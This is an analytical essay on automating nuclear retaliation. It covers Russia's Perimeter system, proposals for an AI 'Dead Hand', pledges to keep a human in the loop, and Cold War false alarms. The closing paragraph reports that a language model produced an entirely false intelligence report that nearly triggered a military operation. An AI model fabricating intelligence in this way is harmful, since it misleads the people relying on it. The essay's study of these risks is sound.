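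Belyakov's paper said that the fully automatic system should come "with a notification to the adversary". As Podvig explains the idea, Moscow would tell Washington during a period of threat that the system was now active, which would discourage a decapitation strike. Soviet leaders rejected the fully automatic system and kept the existence of the more cautious one secret. Their choice counts against the view that states adopt Kahn's logic whenever they are frightened enough, since they were frightened, had the technology, and had heard the advantage from an official.

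### American and British arrangements

The United States had command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System used Minuteman missiles to carry radio transmitters that could broadcast launch orders if other communications failed. Danilevich told his American interviewer that the Soviet Union later built the same type of system. The main difference was that American missile and bomber crews still had to act on the message, whereas the Soviet signal could launch a missile even if the silo's crew was dead.

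The Americans dealt with decapitation mainly by delegating launch authority to senior commanders in advance. Blair reports that versions of this arrangement lasted until at least the mid-1980s. He says the conditions were much like Perimeter's, in that a commander had to have lost contact with the national authorities and there had to be signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He described it as the American "version of the doomsday machine", with less machinery and more people who could give the order.

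It is unclear which arrangement was safer. American commanders were senior officers who could weigh what they knew, but delegating authority to them increased the number of people who might misjudge a crisis. Perimeter needed permission from Soviet leaders each time, and then relied on a few junior people with a list of conditions.

In Britain, each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. These letters of last resort stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. Before opening a letter, the commander himself, not a sensor, would have to determine that the British state had stopped functioning.

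The letters are publicly known but their contents are secret, so a rival knows that retaliation is possible but not whether a prime minister has ordered it. A prime minister who privately wrote "do not retaliate" would be making a doomsday threat with no commitment to carry it out, and the threat would work just as well as long as the letter stayed sealed. The arrangement depends on submarines that an enemy cannot find. The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land-based missiles, which had to survive an attack and then receive an order quickly.

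### What is known about Perimeter today

Russia seems to have kept and modernised the command rockets. *The Structure and Operations* reported in 2001 that a newer version, Perimeter-RTs, had replaced older missiles with modified SS-25s. Accounts from 2009 conflict on how active the system was. Hoffman told ABC News of signs that Russia had begun to shut down parts of it, while Blair saw no reason to think so and Thompson said it was running at a lower level of alert. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed to a Russian newspaper that Perimeter was operational.

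Since then, public discussion of Perimeter has added little information. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 President Putin told officials to keep upgrading Russia's nuclear command systems, however modern they already were. The article also mentioned reports about Perimeter but did not quote Putin on it. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, had warned in 2018 that Perimeter might stop being effective if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles such as the Pershing II, which it did in 2019.

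Nobody outside the Russian government can say with confidence how much of the process is automatic now. Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably survived from Soviet times, because the geography and the shortage of warning time have not changed, but he accepts that some may be different. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on an incoming missile attack as grounds for using nuclear weapons. In 2024 the government widened this to cover mass launches of other air and space weapons. Under this doctrine, Russia could launch on warning, without waiting for explosions as Perimeter's officers had to.

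In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, used the name Dead Hand as a public threat in an online exchange with President Trump. On 1 August Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to change position in response.

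## The dispute over automating nuclear retaliation

Soviet leaders turned down a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation in the 1980s. The best-known recent proposal for one came from Lowther and McGiffin (2019). *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", because new weapons were leaving the president too little time to respond to an attack. McGiffin is a retired colonel, and the two have more than forty years' combined experience of American nuclear forces.

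### Shrinking warning times

Lowther and McGiffin write that a nuclear command system has to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct forces to carry it out. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Intercontinental missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might arrive six minutes after launch. Radar might miss stealthy cruise missiles because they fly low and take winding routes. An attacker could fire them first to destroy parts of the command system.

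Six minutes is close to a worst case. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers only about 550 kilometres in that time, so it would have to be launched from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near its target. The fear isn't new, since Soviet leaders expected a Pershing II to reach Moscow just as quickly. But the pressure to respond fast may be spreading. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports American claims that China is moving towards launch on warning, and cites a retired Chinese officer who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's warheads landed. It found no direct link so far between AI and these preparations.

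Before turning to AI, Lowther and McGiffin considered three other remedies. The United States could put its land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos, so that more would survive a surprise attack. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. They called this antithetical to American values but perhaps better than the destruction of American society. Or it could station cruise missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders would have as little warning as the American president. They hoped shared fear would then lead to arms control, as they believed it had before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

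An automated response looks less extreme than its name suggests when compared with a policy of striking first. But mobile missiles would ease the problem without requiring a faster response, as American submarines already do. They would not remove the danger of a decapitation strike, which also worries Lowther and McGiffin. However, Lowther and McGiffin do not estimate how likely such a strike is, or explain why delegating authority to surviving commanders, as American presidents did during the Cold War, would no longer work.

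The 2019 article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" was more tentative than its title. It said AI was "no panacea" and pointed out that a machine can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot practise nuclear war. Its main complaint was that existing plans for new weapons did nothing about the shrinking time available to respond to an attack.

### Decisions made in advance

Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) were firmer and more detailed in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. In peacetime, a newly elected president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The command system would store these responses and run in one of two modes. In manual mode, it would analyse warning data faster than today's system and show the president which stored response best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the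 attack to a stored response and authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so.

Manual mode addresses a real weakness, because according to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the exercises that might prepare them to decide so quickly. But a president could rehearse, and even write down preferred responses, without automating anything.

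The dispute is mostly about automatic mode. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin say they would give AI no authority to decide, because the president would have chosen every response beforehand. This is only half true, because the machine would still decide whether a particular kind of attack was happening, which is the decision that matters in a false alarm.

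Automatic mode would respond to weapons still in flight, whereas Perimeter apparently waited for explosions and for a decision by officers in a bunker. It would automate launch on warning, and so lose the main safety argument for Perimeter, which was that leaders did not have to rush. It would avoid the oddity of a secret deterrent, since the adversary would know about it.

Lowther and McGiffin would guard against false alarms by having several algorithms of different designs assess each piece of data, with a person stepping in if the algorithms disagreed. If there are three algorithms, each mistakes a harmless reading for an attack once in a thousand times, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in a billion readings. But they would probably use the same sensors. If one reading in 100,000 is so misleading that any algorithm would get it wrong, all three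 will be wrong together at least that often, which is 10,000 times more often than if their errors were independent.

The United States guards against shared errors by checking its infrared satellites against radar, and Lowther and McGiffin would keep this kind of redundancy. But radar is least likely to confirm the stealthy missiles that worry them. If an automated system waited for its sensors to agree, a person would have only minutes left to decide how to respond to such an attack, which is the situation they want to avoid. If the system did not wait, it would raise more false alarms.

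Automatic mode would make its owner safer only if it lowered the risk of an attack by more than it raised the risk of a mistaken launch. Lowther and McGiffin do not estimate how much it would change either risk.

### The case for keeping the decision human

Few specialists support automating nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) report in *Delegating Destruction* that nearly all scholars, including those fairly hopeful about AI in nuclear systems, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

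One reason not to automate retaliation is that machines fail. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. People had too little time to step in, and although share prices recovered, nobody could undo a nuclear strike.

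Machine learning is also unusually ill-suited to nuclear command, because there have been so few nuclear crises to learn from. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says that nobody can observe how such a system reaches its conclusions, so a false warning may look accurate. An enemy could try to hack the system to start a war or prevent retaliation. Su and colleagues note that corrupted training data could also distort the system's advice.

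Lowther and McGiffin partly answer this objection by limiting algorithms to narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch, for which sensors already collect plenty of data. This is reasonable for detection, but it helps less in working out what a launch means, because there are hardly any real attacks to compare it with.

A person assessing a warning can use knowledge that no sensor has to judge whether relations are bad enough for an attack, or whether an enemy would attack in that way. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Cox and Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote in an earlier version of their paper, add a moral argument. They support many nuclear uses of AI but want accountable people to weigh the ethics of a launch.

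A frightened person with six minutes to decide is still not a reliable safeguard, so the case for human judgement is partly a case for forces and procedures that give people time to use it. Human judgement also has the drawback that applied to Perimeter's officers. Someone who might refuse to launch on a false warning might also refuse after a real attack, and automation removes both possibilities.

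### Whether leaders would hand it over

The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the whole debate is a distraction because no government is ever likely to delegate a launch decision to a machine. It gives some technical reasons, such as the lack of training data and how easily an opponent might manipulate the system's inputs, but its main reason is political. Leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. In a democracy, voters would punish the attempt, since only 3% of Americans would trust information from AI almost all the time. Dictators are even less willing to share power, and in China one man holds the authority to launch.

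The commentary also argues that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for fast-moving conventional wars, in which they must find, hit and recheck thousands of targets. Most nuclear targets are large, and planners choose them in advance. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence of what one government was trying to buy, although published requests might omit its most secret projects.

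The political argument works well against an AI that tells a president what to do, but it is weaker against Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. Under their proposal, the president would make the decision himself, in advance, for a time when he might be dead. American presidents accepted something similar in the Furtherance orders for automatic retaliation. For a leader who fears a decapitation strike, the alternative to a machine may be no retaliation, or retaliation by somebody else.

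That could matter most to dictators. AI Frontiers expects them to keep control for themselves, and they probably would while they are alive. But a dictator who distrusts his generals might trust a machine more than them to avenge him. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, suggest that claims of automation may be more believable when they come from such regimes. They agree that most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, with exceptions for states that fear decapitation or a rapid conventional defeat, or that are already losing a war and feel they must gamble.

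AI Frontiers accepts much of Lowther and McGiffin's diagnosis. It says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut decision time from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten, because sensors would detect them late. It proposes limiting those weapons rather than automating the response. If the limits fail, the time pressure that led Lowther and McGiffin to their proposal will remain.

### How British voters and MPs reacted to an automated threat

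A state might also automate its weapons to get its way in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether a nuclear threat is more believable when a machine would carry it out. All three used a hypothetical scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there.

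In the automated version, Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO has done so. He announces that Russian AI will launch it without further orders if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the non-automated version, he makes the same explicit threat but keeps the launch decision for himself. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed his orders. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, and said whether they would support defying it.

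| | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800, in September 2023 | About 1,060, in February 2024 | 117, in October 2024 |
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | None: about 39% with or without it |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% without automation | Lower, but not statistically significant | About 9 points lower |
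| Effect on the perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The first public sample read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this sentence might exaggerate the effect, since a real system could have an override, so they removed it for the second public sample and the MPs. The second public sample still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that part of the first result depended on that sentence.

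The experiments also included an ambiguous threat, in which Putin gave his warning without mentioning nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz report the comparison in the published paper's appendix, and the earlier version gives more of the figures. In the first sample, 35% thought nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, compared with 56% after an explicit one, whether automated or not. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, making the threat explicit raised the average estimate of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. The estimate was 34.3% after the ambiguous threat, 38.5% after the ordinary explicit threat and 39.1% after the automated one.

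The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, which is puzzling because they thought it no more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can bargain with one, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. But the simple condition *q* × *D* > *G* depends only on the average estimate of *q*, the chance of punishment, so being less sure of that estimate changes nothing unless people dislike uncertainty for its own sake, as many do. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs thought an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters.

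The finding could also be partly chance. Nine points in a sample of 117 is a net shift of ten or eleven people. On the full seven-point scale of support, the difference was only 0.18, according to the earlier version. If automation made no difference, a gap of at least nine points would appear about 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence from a single test, but it is weaker here because the experiment measured several outcomes. Each MP also read both versions of the threat, in random order, and may have answered the second with the first in mind.

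Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automated nuclear threats to make people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and more opposed to disarmament than ordinary nuclear threats would. They found no significant difference among the public, perhaps because both kinds of threat had pushed answers close to the limits of the scale. This removes one possible reason not to automate, but only for a state that would otherwise have made an explicit threat.

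### What the targets of a threat can reveal

All these respondents were on the side being threatened, so their answers help to show whether a government would gain anything by automating a threat, which affects whether it would want to. If the British public and MPs had ignored automation, there would be much less reason to expect anyone to use it for blackmail. The gain looks real but modest, since even after an explicit threat, between 42% and 47% of the first sample still supported defying Putin.

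The respondents' answers cannot show whether a government would build such a system. The government's leaders would have to weigh the reward against the risk of an accidental launch, their own loss of control and the chance that an enemy would attack while they were building it. Evidence of how they would decide would have to come from the state's officials or records. The Soviet decision against full automation is more informative about this than any survey of British voters.

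The experiments also told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Real governments would lack that certainty. A state would have to persuade its enemies that its system was on without showing them the source code, because they might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, a government also has a reason to bluff by announcing a system and leaving it off, hoping to get the benefit without the danger. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat may work even if the target thinks the system only might be real. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

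Finally, the threat over Estonia was meant to protect a conquest, whereas Perimeter and the system proposed by Lowther and McGiffin are meant to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack. A threat to retaliate is easier to believe even without automation, so automation might add less to it. But automation might add a great deal if the enemy thinks its attack could kill everyone able to order retaliation. The British experiments cannot show which is true.

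### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons use. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Main commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions (2022, reaffirmed in May 2026) |
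| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times" (2022) |
| France | Human control over all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use (2022, in a joint paper with Britain and the United States) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" (2026) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control (2026) |
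| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The Chinese commitment came from a November 2024 meeting between Chinese leader Xi Jinping and then American president Joe Biden. Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* describes an earlier appeal by an American arms control official for both countries to match Washington's promise. According to AI Frontiers, the agreement was easy to reach because neither man would ever have considered the alternative. If so, the agreement is weak evidence that either government gave anything up, although it may still restrain a successor who is more tempted. In a November 2025 white paper, China added that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and that weapons systems must remain under human control.

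The United States has also put a version of the principle into law. Under Section 1638 of its defence authorisation act for 2025, AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On a plain reading, Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would violate this policy, because nobody would act between the warning and the launch. A defender might answer that the president acted by switching the system on. The section does not name any design that it rules out.

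Russia has moved more slowly. In December 2024 it told the United Nations that it considered human control an important constraint on weapons that use AI, and that a person is responsible for any decision to use force. But it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. In a report for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons, Russia stated that human judgement plays a decisive role in nuclear matters. As recently as October 2025, Su and colleagues had counted Russia and India among the states with no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons.

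In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are abolished. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026), so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

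The United States, Britain and France opposed the resolution even though they had already promised what it demanded. One likely reason is that it opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which no government that relies on deterrence would readily accept. They may also prefer a promise they can interpret for themselves. The United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which a UN committee approved by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

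### What counts as a human in the loop

Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has classified weapons by how much control a human has over their attacks. A human is in the loop if an operator must select and authorise the targets, and *on* the loop if the weapon can act by itself but a person can stop it. If a person can do neither, the human is out of the loop. These definitions work fairly well for a single drone or missile battery. They are harder to apply to a nuclear launch, which involves hundreds of systems and many people, some of whom may have made their decisions years earlier.

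If officers in a bunker had to launch Perimeter's command rockets, the system kept a human in the loop, and a state could rebuild it today without breaking a promise that only people will authorise a launch. Rebuilding it might break Britain's promise of human *political* control, since the officers were not politicians. Yet under Britain's own letters of last resort, a submarine commander would act on the instructions of a prime minister who might be dead. That is presumably political control, but a president's stored instructions to a machine would be political control in much the same sense. The difference is that the commander can look for other evidence that Britain has been destroyed, and can hesitate.

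Governments have also not said which steps humans must perform. Su and colleagues point out that even "nuclear command, control and communications" means different things in different countries. In China it refers mainly to software for command and control, while the American term covers everything from watching for attacks to managing the forces. The American promise mentions actions that *inform* the president's decision, so it could extend to early warning. But it does not specify whether an analyst must examine the raw satellite data or may just approve an algorithm's output.

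A machine can shape the decision to retaliate without making it. A president might learn of an attack from an AI system that judges it to be real, then choose from three responses the system recommends. He would give the order himself, so a human would be in the loop. But if the system is wrong, he may have no independent way of knowing, and people under stress tend to trust a machine's output. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that decision-support systems create new routes to nuclear war, and that existing efforts to reduce the risk do not adequately address them.

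Even with a clearer definition, compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but automatic launch depends on software. The control room could have the same screens and officers in both of Lowther and McGiffin's modes, and a government could change modes after the inspectors left. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let a rival read the code. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) therefore recommends limits that states impose on themselves, along with uses of AI that strengthen human oversight.

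Schwartz and Horowitz still want a binding treaty against automated launch, although they think verifying it might be impossible. A state caught cheating would face more serious consequences if it had made a formal promise, especially if each state also wrote the ban into its own law. They also recommend that nuclear-armed states strengthen their second-strike forces, which would make automation less tempting whether or not anyone could inspect the software.

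### The position in late 2026

There is no public evidence that any state has automated the decision to launch with modern AI. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026) reported that AI for nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence and office work. Some nuclear uses were still advancing, such as protecting command systems against cyberattack. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) is more alarming. It describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to put AI into both their conventional and nuclear command systems. The two accounts are compatible if most of the race involves conventional systems, but secrecy makes it hard to tell.

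The Arms Control Association calls the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but "insufficient", and says that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to put it into practice. It proposes a formal commitment by the major nuclear powers and technical talks on "firebreaks", which would automatically block any action by an AI system that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also wants states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would remove much of the time pressure behind Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) had already urged governments to work out exactly how much human control they need and to set clear red lines.

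Talks on autonomous weapons in general have also moved slowly. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers weakened an agreement on such weapons. The countries agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future rules would be legally binding.

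## How deterrents can fail when nobody wants a war

A state that plans to retaliate has to know when it is under attack. American and Soviet warning systems gave false alarms several times during the Cold War, and Russian radar crews mistook a research rocket for a missile in 1995. Nobody launched a weapon in response, but people still disagree about how much that was due to good design and how much to luck.

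### What the screens showed

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The same picture appeared at other command posts, so operators could not blame a local fault. According to Kimball (2019), bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command aircraft took off. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, and after eight minutes NORAD concluded there was no attack, according to the National Security Archive.

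The false missile attack came from a training tape. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) explains that a technician had put the tape in a computer that somehow sent its contents to the main warning centres. According to a memorandum to President Carter, held by the National Security Archive, the system then worked as its designers intended and automatically passed the false warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

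Before dawn on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty officer ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Within about three minutes, NORAD replied that no sensor had detected anything. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Another screen, at the Pentagon, showed 220 missiles as having already landed. During the 33-minute alert, a command aircraft in the Pacific took off.

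A 47-cent computer chip had failed. NORAD constantly sent out messages to check that its lines were working. These messages gave the number of incoming missiles, which was normally zero, but the chip was inserting twos. Three days later, engineers were running the same equipment to reproduce the error when the false warnings returned, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when he learned that the warning was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980. Kimball's date seems more likely because he reports a warning of 2,200 missiles, and the faulty chip behind the June 1980 alarm produced twos.

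On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, and he had doubts about the new system. He treated the warning as false, though he later said he had never been completely sure. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

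The last well-known case happened after the Cold War, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. To Russian radar crews it looked like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile might have been meant to blind Russia's radars with a high-altitude explosion at the start of a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the crews. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

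### The war scare of 1983

Soviet leaders also looked for signs of an attack well before any missile was launched. In 1981 the KGB began an intelligence programme called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB told its officers abroad to watch for preparations, such as lights on late in defence ministries, blood drives and unusual movements by senior officials.

Under VRYAN, Moscow asked its officers for evidence of an attack but rarely for evidence against one. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said his colleagues sent alarming reports they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation. Lit windows at a ministry are also poor evidence of an attack, because officials work late for many reasons.

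The KGB also had a computer model that, according to a 1990 study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, combined about 40,000 weighted items into a score for Soviet power, with American power set at 100. The Soviet Union would supposedly be safe from a first strike at 60 or above. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The KGB seems to have built the model on the assumption that the United States would attack once it was strong enough, which was the belief that most needed testing. A bad year for the Soviet economy would therefore have looked like a growing danger of war, whatever the United States intended.

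In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the American air force in Europe, advised against raising the Western alert in response. The advisory board thought his advice was fortunate, because he gave it without knowing how worried Moscow might be. It concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without meaning to.

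Other analysts doubt that there was much of a scare. In a 1984 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles reached a similar conclusion from Eastern bloc archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). The aircraft alerts are fairly well established, but the evidence that leaders in Moscow expected an attack that week is much weaker. A cautious military might order such alerts during any large enemy exercise.

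### How close any of this came to war

Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses a 1980 Senate inquiry to argue that American false warnings never came close to causing a war. Huessy is defending land-based missiles against critics who say that they are on a hair trigger, but the record gives him some support. American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 low-level conferences a year about possible launches, and judged fewer than 100 of them a potential threat to North America. The alarm of 3 June 1980 reached the second of three conference levels. Nobody had ever called a conference at the third level, which brings in the president.

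Officials at the time were more worried. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, listened to the conference call of 3 June and found it "eerie". He had already objected in 1979 to a plan to launch missiles on electronic warning. In a memorandum published by the archive, he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack, and that the retaliation would hit empty Soviet silos.

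The people on duty in June 1980 mostly believed the data were wrong, but they followed their procedures anyway. Their checklists were written for an attack that could come at any moment and included no simple way to stop when a screen made no sense. Bomber crews started their engines on 6 June even though everyone had known for three days that the equipment was unreliable. An engine is easy to shut down, so this was not close to a launch, but it shows that a person in the loop can doubt a machine and still do what it prompts.

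Popular accounts of the 1983 alarm probably overstate how much depended on Petrov. According to Podvig, the General Staff would have waited for nuclear explosions before asking for a launch order. Still, the alarm came less than a month after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were at their worst in years. None of these alarms seems to have been one decision away from nuclear war, but the 1983 alarm seems to have been more dangerous than the American ones because Soviet leaders would have been readier to believe it.

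### How much to believe an alarm

Readiness to believe an alarm matters so much because, when real attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is nearly perfect. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and the detector never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on only one day in 100,000. Over ten million days there would be about ten real attacks and a hundred false alarms, so only about 9% of the alarms would be real.

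Real systems have been much worse than this. American computers produced four false warnings between 9 November 1979 and 6 June 1980, or roughly one every 50 days. That count includes a warning in May that lasted only a few seconds. The table shows the chance that an alarm is real for both kinds of detector, depending on how likely an attack was that day.

| Chance of an attack that day | False alarm one day in 100,000 | False alarm one day in 50 |
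|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 9% | 0.005% |
| One in 10,000 | 91% | 0.5% |
| One in 100 | 99.9% | 34% |

On an ordinary night, a row near the top of the table should apply, and an officer who sees a warning can reasonably assume that something has broken. In a crisis, a lower row applies, and the same warning is far more convincing even though the detector is no better. The detector may even be less reliable, because both sides are moving forces and holding exercises that sensors can misread. VRYAN was similarly dangerous because, by persuading Soviet leaders that an attack was likely, it would have made any false alarm harder to dismiss.

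Checking an alarm against a second kind of sensor helps a great deal, as long as the two are not prone to the same errors. This is why it mattered that radars detected no missiles during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983.

Small yearly risks also add up. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one is about 39%. At 0.1% a year it would be about 5%, and at 5% a year about 92%.

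Nobody knows the true annual risk of such a war, and the absence of one so far narrows it down only a little. Two states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the risk had averaged 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for that long would have been about 2%, so the risk was probably lower. At 1% a year, the chance would have been about 46%. The record therefore gives little reason to prefer an estimate of 0.1% to one of 1%, although over a century a 0.1% annual risk adds up to about 10% and a 1% annual risk to about 63%.

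### People who rely on machines

War games let researchers watch people make decisions that almost nobody makes in real life. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer had 580 players play out a crisis between nuclear states. They varied whether each group had a cyber exploit (a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system) and whether its own system was vulnerable. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups that held an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

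The games gave little support to many strategists' expectation that the vulnerable side would be the dangerous one, striking early for fear of losing control of its weapons. Groups with an exploit were more aggressive because they were too confident that it would work. But vulnerable groups were more inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it, which raises the risk of an accident later. Players know that nobody will die, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often real governments would attack. The difference between groups is more useful because they all faced the same artificial conditions.

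Overconfidence in machines is also common outside war games. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much and to overlook problems that the machine has not flagged. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit and gave some students an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid did not flag an event, its users responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. Some users also followed wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

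Experience with AI may reduce the problem. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. These results are a reason to train officers well, but they are less reassuring about presidents, who may first examine such a system closely during an emergency.

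Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during that spring's war with Iran, an intelligence report had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. This was entirely false. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*. Military aircraft were already in the air for an operation to board the ship when somebody found the error, and one source thought that it had "almost started a war".

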